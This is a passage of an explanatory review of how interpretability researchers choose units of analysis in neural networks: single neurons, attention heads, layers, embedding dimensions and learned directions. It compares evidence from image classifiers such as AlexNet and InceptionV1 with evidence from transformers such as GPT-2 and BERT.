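# Choosing the unit of analysis when interpreting neural networks: single dimensions, attention heads or whole layers

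## The parts of a neural network that can serve as units of analysis

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers in a series of stages, called layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, sums the products, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good. The resulting network often works very well without anyone knowing how. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Its researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes on the way from a particular input to its output, and try to work out what role these numbers play.

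Anyone interpreting a neural network must first decide which of its numbers belong together. A unit of analysis is the part of a network that an explanation treats as one thing with one role, and it can be as small as one number or as large as a whole layer. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the choice to reverse engineering ordinary software. Someone who takes apart a compiled program sees the computer's memory without variable names, and has to work out where each variable begins and ends and what it stands for. If the divisions are wrong, the pieces have no meaning of their own. According to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), for example, a study of single neurons will reveal little if the network keeps its information in combinations of them.

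### One token's path through a transformer layer

Most current language models are transformers, and the candidate units are easiest to see in a small one. Researchers often study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports that the model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, vectors of 768 numbers between the layers, and 3,072 hidden units in the second half of each layer.

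Suppose the input is "The keys" and the model has to predict the next word. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257) and looks up a vector of 768 numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Each of the 768 coordinates is an embedding dimension. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added.

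The first half of a layer is the attention sublayer, whose heads move information between token positions. At the position of "keys", a head assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one, which in this case means only "The". It extracts 64 numbers from the stream at each of these positions, takes their weighted average across positions, and multiplies the average by an output matrix that turns 64 numbers back into 768. The head then adds the result to the stream at "keys". Textbooks usually describe the layer as stacking the results $r^1, \dots, r^{12}$ of all twelve heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals a sum of separate contributions, $\sum_h W_O^h r^h$, with one block of the large matrix for each head. A researcher can therefore remove one head and leave the other eleven in that layer unchanged.

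The second half of each layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which processes each position separately. It has one hidden layer, and *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) specifies that its nonlinear function is GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Each hidden unit is a neuron. It computes a weighted sum of the stream's 768 numbers after normalization, applies GELU to the sum, multiplies the result by its own 768 output weights and adds the products to the stream. After twelve such layers, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model has predicted correctly if "are" scores higher than "is".

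Directions and subspaces can also serve as units, although they do not appear in a diagram of the architecture. A direction is a weighted combination of dimensions, such as 0.6 times one coordinate plus 0.8 times another, and a vector's extent along it is a single number. A subspace is the space spanned by several directions. For example, an attention head in GPT-2 small can only write into a subspace of at most 64 dimensions within the 768-dimensional residual stream, because everything it moves passes through 64 numbers.

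| Unit | How many in GPT-2 small | What one of them is |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 12 | a vector of 768 numbers at each token position |
| Sublayer | 24 | also a vector of 768 numbers |
| Attention head | 144 | 64 numbers per position, expanded to 768 |
| Embedding dimension | 768 | one coordinate of the stream, at every depth |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | one number per position |
| Set of MLP neurons | 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ − 1 | any selection from the row above |
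| Direction or subspace | infinitely many | any weighted combination, or the span of several |

There are 48 neurons for every dimension of the stream. All of them have to communicate through it.

### Why a coordinate can be arbitrary

The 768 embedding dimensions may not each stand for something, and a case with two dimensions shows why.

Let the first coordinate of a vector be 1 for plural words and 0 for singular ones, and the second 1 for animals and 0 for everything else. Then "keys" is (1, 0), "dog" is (0, 1) and "dogs" is (1, 1). Now rotate everything by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

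$$y_1 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}},$$

which puts "keys" at (0.71, 0.71), "dog" at (−0.71, 0.71) and "dogs" at (0, 1.41). Each coordinate now mixes both concepts. A researcher who looked only at the second would see the same value for "keys" and for "dog" and wonder what the two have in common.

The next layer loses no information if its weights change to match. It previously used the weights (1, 0) to read off whether a word is plural. It now uses (0.71, 0.71), and 0.71 times $y_1$ plus 0.71 times $y_2$ gives back $x_1$. The same holds in any number of dimensions. If $Q$ is a rotation and the next layer computes $Wx$, then $(WQ^\top)(Qx)$ equals $Wx$ because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. So infinitely many versions of the network behave identically, and a coordinate matches a concept in only a few of them.

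Applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate takes this freedom away. The simplest is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. In the original coordinates "dog" is (0, 1), and ReLU does not change it. In the rotated coordinates it is (−0.71, 0.71), which ReLU turns into (0, 0.71). Rotating that back gives (0.5, 0.5), a word that is half plural and half animal, so the two versions of the network no longer compute the same function. We can still reorder the neurons without changing the function, but we can't blend them.

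In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that a layer of this kind has a privileged basis. That is, something about the architecture makes its coordinates special, so single coordinates may carry meaning. They reserve the word "neuron" for these coordinates, while other writers use it for any coordinate of any activation vector, including embedding dimensions. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether concepts line up with neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they do.

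The residual stream has no such function acting on its coordinates. Every sublayer multiplies the stream by a matrix before doing anything nonlinear, and by another matrix before adding its result. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) writes an MLP sublayer as $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. If we rotate the stream, put the reverse rotation into $W_{\text{in}}$ and put the rotation itself into $W_{\text{out}}$, $\sigma$ receives the same numbers as before. Ashkboos and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this invariance for whole transformers and use it to compress them. The only complication is the normalizing step. If it only rescales the vector by its overall size, rotating before or after it gives the same result, because rotation does not change a vector's length. GPT-2's version also subtracts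 the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues handle this by moving the subtraction into the neighboring weight matrices.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) supports this argument with an experiment that trained a transformer with the simpler normalization, then applied the same random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The model's prediction error rose on average, but by much less than it varies between training runs that start from different random numbers. In theory, then, an embedding dimension is no better a unit than any other direction, although some coordinates of trained models do stand out in practice, probably as a side effect of the training algorithm.

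### Polysemantic units and superposition

A polysemantic unit responds to several seemingly unrelated things, as the second coordinate did after the rotation. That example had two concepts and two dimensions, so rotating the axes back was enough to separate the concepts.

Superposition is a harder case because no rotation can give every concept its own coordinate. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this by training a small model to compress five input features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the model kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the model stored all five, spread around the plane like the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring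 directions are 72 degrees apart, so a fully active feature looks like its neighbor at strength 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees). This interference is tolerable because two features are seldom active together, and a small negative offset before the ReLU cuts off the faint false signals.

Large language models may not do the same, and the toy-model paper calls it very unclear what to generalize to real networks. The evidence that many neurons are polysemantic is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Still, the hypothesis has shaped the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes a growing shift away from neurons and toward "features", meaning any representation in a model that corresponds to a concept people can understand.

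The usual tool for finding such features is the sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. It takes an activation vector $h$ and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The vector $f$ is usually much longer than $h$. Training pushes $\hat{h}$ toward $h$ while keeping nearly all entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry has its own direction, called a learned feature, which is one column of $W_d$. The autoencoder describes any activation as a sum of a few of these directions. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

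Rewriting activations as learned features loses some information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reports that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million learned features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that the set of features also isn't unique. Learned features are therefore less clearly parts of the network than neurons, which the network contains whether or not anyone trains a second model.

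### Probing, ablation and patching

After choosing a unit, researchers mostly use three methods to connect it to a concept or a behavior.

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. For example, one might collect the 768 numbers at the end of layer 6 for thousands of nouns and train a probe to tell singular from plural. If the probe succeeds on new nouns, the activations contain that information in some form. The network may not use it, however, because activations can correlate with a concept without affecting how the network handles that concept. A powerful enough probe may even learn the distinction itself instead of extracting it from the activations.

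Ablation means switching a unit off and observing what changes. The simplest method sets the unit's activation to zero. But zero may be an abnormal value for that unit, in which case researchers can learn little about its normal role from the result. Many therefore use the unit's average activation over a body of text instead. A drop in performance shows that something in the unit mattered for the task, but not what. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Removing it could make a model worse at choosing between "is" and "are" after that word, even though the neuron has no general role in grammar. Ablation can also make an attention head look less important than it was, because other heads sometimes compensate for its removal.

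Activation patching is more targeted. It copies a unit's value from one run of the model into another. Run the model on "The key" and measure $m$, the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are". Run it on "The keys" and save the activations. Then run "The key" again with a single unit set to its value from the "keys" run. The change in $m$ is the unit's indirect effect,

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(V = v \mid x) - m(\mathrm{do}(V = v') \mid x),$$

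where $v$ is the unit's own value, $v'$ is the borrowed one and "do" marks the experimenter's interference. If $m$ falls from, say, 0.6 to 0.1, the effect is 0.5. Since the two inputs differ only in grammatical number, the unit must carry something that depends on number. The price is that the test misses whatever contributes to the task without depending on that contrast.

The direction of patching also affects which units appear to matter. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a toy circuit for the phrase "Nobel Peace", in which the embeddings of the two words and an attention head in the first layer all feed into one neuron in the second. Patching corrupted values into a normal run shows that the embeddings, the head and the neuron are all necessary. When normal values are patched into a corrupted run instead, only the neuron restores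 the behavior, because its normal value already contains the contributions of the other two. A researcher who ran only the second test would report a single neuron and miss the rest of the circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally against calling whatever responds to patching "the mechanism" of a behavior, because another set of components might have shifted the output just as well.

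### What makes one unit better than another

Mueller and colleagues organize their whole survey of the field around this choice. They use the term "mediator" for a unit of analysis, since it stands between the input and the output in a causal chain, and they are among the writers who call every coordinate a neuron. They judge each kind of unit by four criteria:

- sparsity: the explanation uses as little of the network as possible;
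- generality: it covers a wide range of inputs;
- selectivity: it captures the phenomenon in question and little else;
- faithfulness: it stays true to what the original network computes.

A fifth, human understandability, matters mainly when the aim is to explain a behavior. It matters less when a researcher wants to test an existing hypothesis or only wants to know where in the network to intervene.

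Whole layers do well on generality. There are so few that even a slow method can try them all. They do badly on sparsity and selectivity, and patching a whole layer reveals nothing about mechanism. Everything the model passes on has to go through the layer, so replacing its entire output with the output from another input produces the model's answer to that other input. Mueller and colleagues conclude that layers are generally too coarse for explaining behavior, but may be good enough for locating or editing it, and useful for narrowing down a search for smaller units.

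Neurons are small and easy to list, and because they are part of the network itself, they cannot be artifacts of an extra model. However, many are polysemantic. The survey rates them low for explaining behavior and higher for testing hypotheses and for localization. It rates attention heads about the same. There are far fewer heads than neurons, and they show how a model combines information from several words, which a neuron at one position cannot do by itself. But a head's output is a whole vector, and Mueller and colleagues consider heads "almost always polysemantic".

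Directions and subspaces rate highest for selectivity and understandability. However, there are infinitely many of them, so researchers can't check them one by one. Finding them takes some form of training, which can introduce things that the network never contained. The survey still recommends starting with directions, such as those from a sparse autoencoder, when a researcher wants to explain a behavior and has no hypothesis yet.

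These verdicts summarize a literature in which, Mueller and colleagues complain, most studies invent their own tests and compare only methods that use the same kind of unit. Few studies compare different kinds of unit directly, and their results do not all favor the same method. In one that Mueller and colleagues cite, removing learned features reduced a model's bias more effectively than removing neurons. In another, directions found with labeled examples beat learned features by a wide margin. Sharkey and colleagues are more pessimistic about the architecture's own parts, arguing that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers. They cite evidence that some representations extend over several layers, in which case even a whole layer would be too small a unit.

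Small and large units therefore expose a researcher to different mistakes. Someone who tests all 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small for a match with a concept, using a test that an irrelevant neuron passes one time in a thousand, should expect about 37 matches by chance. And if the concept is spread over hundreds of neurons, each neuron's contribution may be too weak to notice. With only twelve layers to test, chance matches are a smaller worry, and a whole layer includes everything present at that depth. But a probe of a whole layer in GPT-2 small can combine 768 numbers freely, and it may well find a combination that predicts the concept but that no later part of the network uses.

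## Neurons in image classifiers compared with random directions and principal components

Researchers were already arguing about units of analysis in 2013, when they were most interested in image classifiers. Most of these networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every location in the image, so each hidden unit produces a map of activations, with high values wherever its pattern occurs. Researchers usually count the whole map as a single neuron. AlexNet, a 2012 network that appears in much of this work, has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by fully connected layers such as fc1, where each neuron has only one activation per image.

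### Random directions and labeled concepts

The usual way to find out what a neuron responded to was to collect the images that activated it most and look for something they had in common. In symbols, one searched a set of images $\mathcal{I}$ for

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for image $x$ and $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$. They tried this on a network that read handwritten digits and on AlexNet. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a neuron. One random direction, for example, picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that meaning lay in "the space, rather than the individual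 units".

Szegedy and colleagues' evidence was a few rows of images, which they judged by eye. Images that score very high in the same direction tend to have similar activations, so some resemblance is likely whatever the direction. Resemblance is also more likely among handwritten digits because there are only ten kinds. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged, too, that looking at the highest-scoring images does not explain how a network behaves on other images.

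Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgment by eye with a score. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colors and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. For each neuron $k$, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the collection. They enlarged the neuron's activation map to the size of the image and marked every pixel above that level. If $M_k$ is the set of marked pixels and $L_c$ the set that people have labeled with concept $c$, the score is the overlap divided by the total area that the two cover,

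$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}.$$

Suppose a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 400 pixels belong to both. The score is 400/2,100, or 0.19. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This cutoff is lenient, because a neuron and a concept that cover 1,000 pixels each would pass with an overlap of 77. According to the paper, other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. A layer's overall score is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts its neurons detect.

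Among the neurons that people could interpret in conv5, a later layer, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In conv1, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because the collection had few suitable names for simple visual patterns.

Bau and colleagues then tested the claim about random directions. They multiplied the activation vector of the 256 conv5 neurons in a scene-classifying AlexNet by a random rotation $Q$, which made each of the 256 new coordinates a random mixture of all the old ones. If neurons were no more likely than other directions to match a concept, about as many coordinates should have matched one after the rotation as before. Instead, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Smaller rotations produced smaller losses. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations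 via Network Dissection* (2017), also reports a large drop for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of object photographs.

The rotation did not change classification accuracy, because the rest of the network can undo it before its next nonlinear step. Rotating "keys" and "dogs" lost no information for the same reason. Training had produced readable coordinates even though a network can classify just as well without them.

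Szegedy and colleagues were partly right, since a fifth of the detectors survived. A random direction can match a concept, but a neuron does so much more often. This result depends on how matches are measured. Network Dissection misses any concept that its collection lacks, and it looks only at the strongest half percent of a neuron's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that other activation ranges lead to different explanations of the same neuron. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that the highest range accounts for only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect. A concept that matches a neuron's strongest activations well may therefore leave most of what the neuron does unexplained.

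### Removing neurons that respond to one class

A neuron can also match a concept and have little influence on the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, investigated this by ablation. They first measured how strongly each neuron favored a single class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

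Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activation for all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images grew.

Selective neurons, such as those that respond mainly to cats, were no more important than the rest (DeepMind, 2018). In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage caused by deleting it was only 0.095. In one for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, mainly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective neurons were again no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that explaining networks through their most selective neurons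 might be misleading. They also noted that they had tested selectivity for classes, not features, so a wheel detector would score low because cars, trucks and bicycles all activate it.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), three of whom had worked on Network Dissection, replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They removed single neurons in much the same way but measured the loss of accuracy on each class separately. In an AlexNet that classifies scenes, removing a conv5 neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy across 365 kinds of scene from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in conv5, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10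 points.

Removing any neuron will affect accuracy on some class more than on the others, and the largest of 365 changes could be big by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore rotated the layer and removed random directions for comparison. Removing a random direction generally reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class by less than removing a neuron did. The classes harmed by removing a neuron also matched what it detected. For example, removing a bed detector reduced accuracy on youth hostels and bedrooms.

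Both results hold because they concern different outcomes. Every class has the same number of test images, so the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops in each class. A drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a neuron that carries a little information about many classes can therefore lower overall accuracy more than removing one that serves only a few. Zhou and colleagues reproduced the earlier finding that removing more selective neurons tends to do less damage to overall accuracy, but they also found that selectivity was a good predictor of the damage to the worst-hit class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter to most classes, others only to particular classes, and some to none.

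Training methods may account for part of the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization, which standardizes each neuron's activations during training, in their convolutional networks and found that it makes neurons less selective. When Zhou and colleagues added it to their AlexNet, single neurons carried less class-specific information. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced that information more. A neuron's usefulness as a unit of explanation therefore depends partly on training choices that engineers made for other reasons.

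Another weakness of ablating one neuron at a time, discussed in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), is that removing any one neuron may do little if several carry the same information. Single-neuron ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective neurons to learn. They may have mattered earlier, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found selectivity to be important in the first epochs, or passes through the training data. Zhou and colleagues got around this redundancy among neurons by removing them in groups. For each class, they repeatedly removed the remaining neuron whose loss reduced accuracy on that class most. Removing five neurons lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random groups made almost no difference. So the information about a class is in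 particular neurons, but usually in more than one.

### Principal components in AlexNet

If several neurons work together, a direction that combines them might be a better unit than any one of them. Principal component analysis is a standard way to find such directions. It takes a large sample of a layer's activation vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many components as neurons. Each component can combine all the neurons in the layer.

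Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared neurons with principal components in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They argue that a good explanation should be complete, meaning that it accurately reflects what the network does, and understandable to people. The full equation of a layer is complete, but people can learn almost nothing from reading it. Dey and colleagues set out to show that explanations of single neurons in AlexNet are both less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components, even though the focus on single neurons is supposed to trade some completeness for clarity.

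Their first measure of completeness is the share of a layer's variance that the top $k$ units account for,

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{Var}(A'_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}(A'_j)},$$

where $A'_i$ is the activation along unit $i$ and the units are in order of decreasing variance. To cover 80% of the variance in fc1, Dey and colleagues needed 42 principal components or 2,782 neurons. Since fc1 has 4,096 neurons, that is about two thirds of the layer. Someone with time to study only a few dozen units would miss nearly everything by choosing neurons.

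The second measure is ablation. Dey and colleagues removed principal components one after another, starting with the one of highest variance, and tracked accuracy on ImageNet. They did the same with neurons. In most layers, accuracy fell faster when they removed components than when they removed neurons.

The user study used a series of image patches for each component or neuron, with the patches representing evenly spaced points from its lowest observed value to its highest. Placed side by side, the patches should show something changing gradually. The 22 participants saw every series both in the right order and shuffled, and had to pick the version with a coherent transition. Guessing would be right half the time. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer of AlexNet, and the gap was largest in conv2, fc1 and fc2.

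The first $k$ principal components by definition capture at least as much variance as any other $k$ orthogonal directions, including neurons, so only the size of the gap is informative. Here the gap is very large, 42 against 2,782. This shows that the neurons in fc1 are strongly correlated, so a few combinations of them capture most of the variance, but it does not show that the neurons are uninterpretable.

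A layer might have two neurons, one for wheels and one for headlights, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. Each neuron accounts for half of the variance. The first principal component, which adds the two, accounts for 95% and could be called "car". By Dey and colleagues' measure, this component is far more complete than either neuron, even though both neurons were already perfectly clear. The second component is wheels minus headlights, which is harder to name than either neuron.

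Explained variance also gives more weight to common features than to rare ones. A neuron that is at 1 for half of all images and at 0 for the rest has a variance of 0.25, while one that is at 1 for only one image in a thousand has a variance of about 0.001. An explanation that covers 80% of the variance could therefore leave out hundreds of rare concepts, some of them vital to a particular class. The ablation test has a related limitation. It measures accuracy over all classes together, which can obscure a large effect on one class, as with Zhou and colleagues' bed neuron. The order of removal matters too. In Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, the total size of a neuron's weights was the best predictor of its effect on overall accuracy, so removing neurons in that order might narrow the gap. Still, the ablation results are the better evidence on completeness, because they show that the network's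 answers depend on these directions, which explained variance alone does not show.

The user study is the most direct evidence about readability, though it is small. It tests whether people can see an orderly change, which they could do without being able to say what was changing. It also does not show that a component corresponds to one variable in the network's own computation. An earlier paper, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), gives a reason to doubt that components do. The paper describes an artificial layer of 28 edge detectors that differed in three known ways: the spacing of the edges, their angle, and whether dark came before light. Principal component analysis missed the angle, while independent component analysis, which does not require perpendicular directions, found all three.

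These results are consistent with Network Dissection. Neurons can be better than random directions, which Bau and colleagues compared them with, and still worse than directions fitted to the data, which Dey and colleagues used.

### The cat-and-car neuron and the retrained networks

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took it as a sign of superposition, which would mean that the network's neurons could never be understood one by one. Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that interpretation, withdrew it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026).

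In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah traced a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They assumed that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, which would mean that the network is building new features from old ones in the ordinary way rather than storing "car". He knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition would require. This is a good argument against treating the circuit as evidence of superposition, but it doesn't settle whether other networks use superposition, which the toy models showed to be possible.

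Cammarata counts the cat-and-car neuron among the examples that the field misread, and gives several ordinary reasons why InceptionV1 looked confusing. Flaws in the architecture made its later layers "overflow", and weak tools for inspecting neurons made those layers look worse than they were. Neurons also broaden during training, a process he calls recursive generalization. His example is a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think the neuron had unrelated jobs. When he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed its least readable neurons, they spread to neighboring features in this way. This explanation is easy to accept for a neuron that covers several breeds of dog, but for cats and cars it requires a chain of similarities connecting the two.

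Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retrained networks. When he and others first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He has since trained versions with architectural improvements that engineers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. He finds 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons in these versions easy to interpret. He also trained networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is evidence against the view that networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron because they lack space, since that view predicts that the smallest networks would be the most confusing. Cammarata makes a similar case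 for language models, where it is more contested.

This counts against one possible reading of Dey and colleagues' results, that neurons in image classifiers are bad units by nature. If the same amount of space and the same data can produce a last layer of readable neurons, the trouble in older networks came at least partly from their design. But Dey and colleagues and Cammarata can both be right, because Dey and colleagues limited their advice to "networks like AlexNet" and Cammarata retrained InceptionV1.

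The measures differ even more than the networks. Cammarata counts how many neurons a person can interpret. Dey and colleagues ask how much of a layer a limited number of units can cover, and whether people find components clearer than neurons. As the wheels and headlights example shows, every neuron in a layer can be readable while a few components capture most of the variance. A count of readable neurons also needs the comparison with random directions that Bau and colleagues made. If people found 99% of random directions in the retrained layer readable too, the figure for neurons would be little evidence that neurons are special. Network Dissection makes that unlikely, but it tested a different network with a stricter definition of a match.

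*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger user study, with 481 participants, that compared neurons with learned directions in two other classifiers, ResNet50 and the older VGG16. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. The researchers sampled 80 neurons per network. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, split the layer's activations on those images into ten directions with no negative weights, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

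In a first experiment, if all the contrasting images showed monkeys, participants could succeed just by avoiding the monkey. Colin and colleagues therefore drew the contrasting images from the same or related categories where they could. Participants then chose correctly 76.2% of the time for neurons and 85.1% for learned directions in ResNet50, and 77.1% and 81.5% in VGG16. The learned directions mattered at least as much to the networks' decisions as the neurons did.

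The two networks seemed about equally easy to understand when judged by their neurons, but ResNet50 seemed easier when judged by learned directions.

These figures support Dey and colleagues' preference for combinations over single neurons, and extend it to a more modern design. ResNet50 has shortcut connections that make deep layers easier to train, yet learned directions had a larger advantage over neurons there than in VGG16. In both networks, learned directions became easier to recognize in deeper layers, while neurons showed no reliable improvement. This is some evidence against the idea that better architecture is enough to make neurons the best unit. But the 76% for ResNet50's neurons is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so many of them did make sense to people. Because each learned direction came from one neuron's own top images, the study shows that a clearer direction often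 exists close to a neuron. It does not show that a set of such directions describes the whole layer better. It would be useful to repeat the study on Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1. If nearly all of its last-layer neurons are as clear as he finds them, learned directions should be only slightly clearer.

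## Single embedding dimensions in BERT and GPT-2

Unlike a neuron in an image classifier, an embedding dimension in a transformer is in theory no more likely to represent a concept than a random direction is. Researchers have studied single dimensions anyway, often in BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in hidden words. Its base version has 12 layers and 768 embedding dimensions, the same as GPT-2 small.

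### One dimension in four collections of text

BERT places a marker token before every input, and many programs use the final vector at that position as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, computed this vector for 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They then picked an embedding dimension (they call it a neuron), sorted each source's sentences by their value in that dimension, and read the top ten.

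For dimension 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event. In the novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a business card out of a pocket. Someone who saw only the Quora questions could reasonably have called dimension 221 a detector of song titles.

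To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-scoring or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single dimensions, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. On average, a dimension had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

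This looks like the opposite of the result in AlexNet, where a random rotation removed most of the concept detectors. Such a difference is expected from the architecture, but the tests also differed. The annotators counted any shared property, even equal length, as a pattern, whereas Network Dissection required a match with a labeled concept. The annotators also judged only 25 dimensions and 33 random directions. A stricter or larger test might have found some advantage for single dimensions.

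Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes for the illusion. One is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from using its vector, so the highest-scoring sentences in one collection lie in a different region of the embedding space from those in another.

Another explanation for the illusion is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences that lie farthest out in some direction are often neighbors, so they share a topic whether or not the direction is related to that topic. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a dimension's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbors in the full space. The two sets of distances overlapped more for dimensions with a pattern (an average score of 0.026) than for those without (0.010).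 This difference supports the explanation, but both scores are low on a scale from 0 to 1, and the test doesn't show how much of the illusion the explanation accounts for.

The last cause is human error. One annotator found 56 patterns per hundred directions, another 160.

Some information was consistent across the four sources. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by their value in a dimension and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. If a token had nothing to do with the dimension, its frequency would rise or fall steadily through all five groups only 1.7% of the time. In any one source, 23 to 30% of token-dimension pairs showed a steady trend. For 1.6% of pairs, or about 15 tokens per dimension, the trend went the same way in all four sources, which would almost never happen by chance. The most frequent of these tokens were quotation marks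 and words such as "can" and "is". An embedding dimension in BERT therefore carries a little stable information about many common words. The researchers compared the trends only with chance, so a random direction might well do the same.

### A few dimensions that dominate similarity

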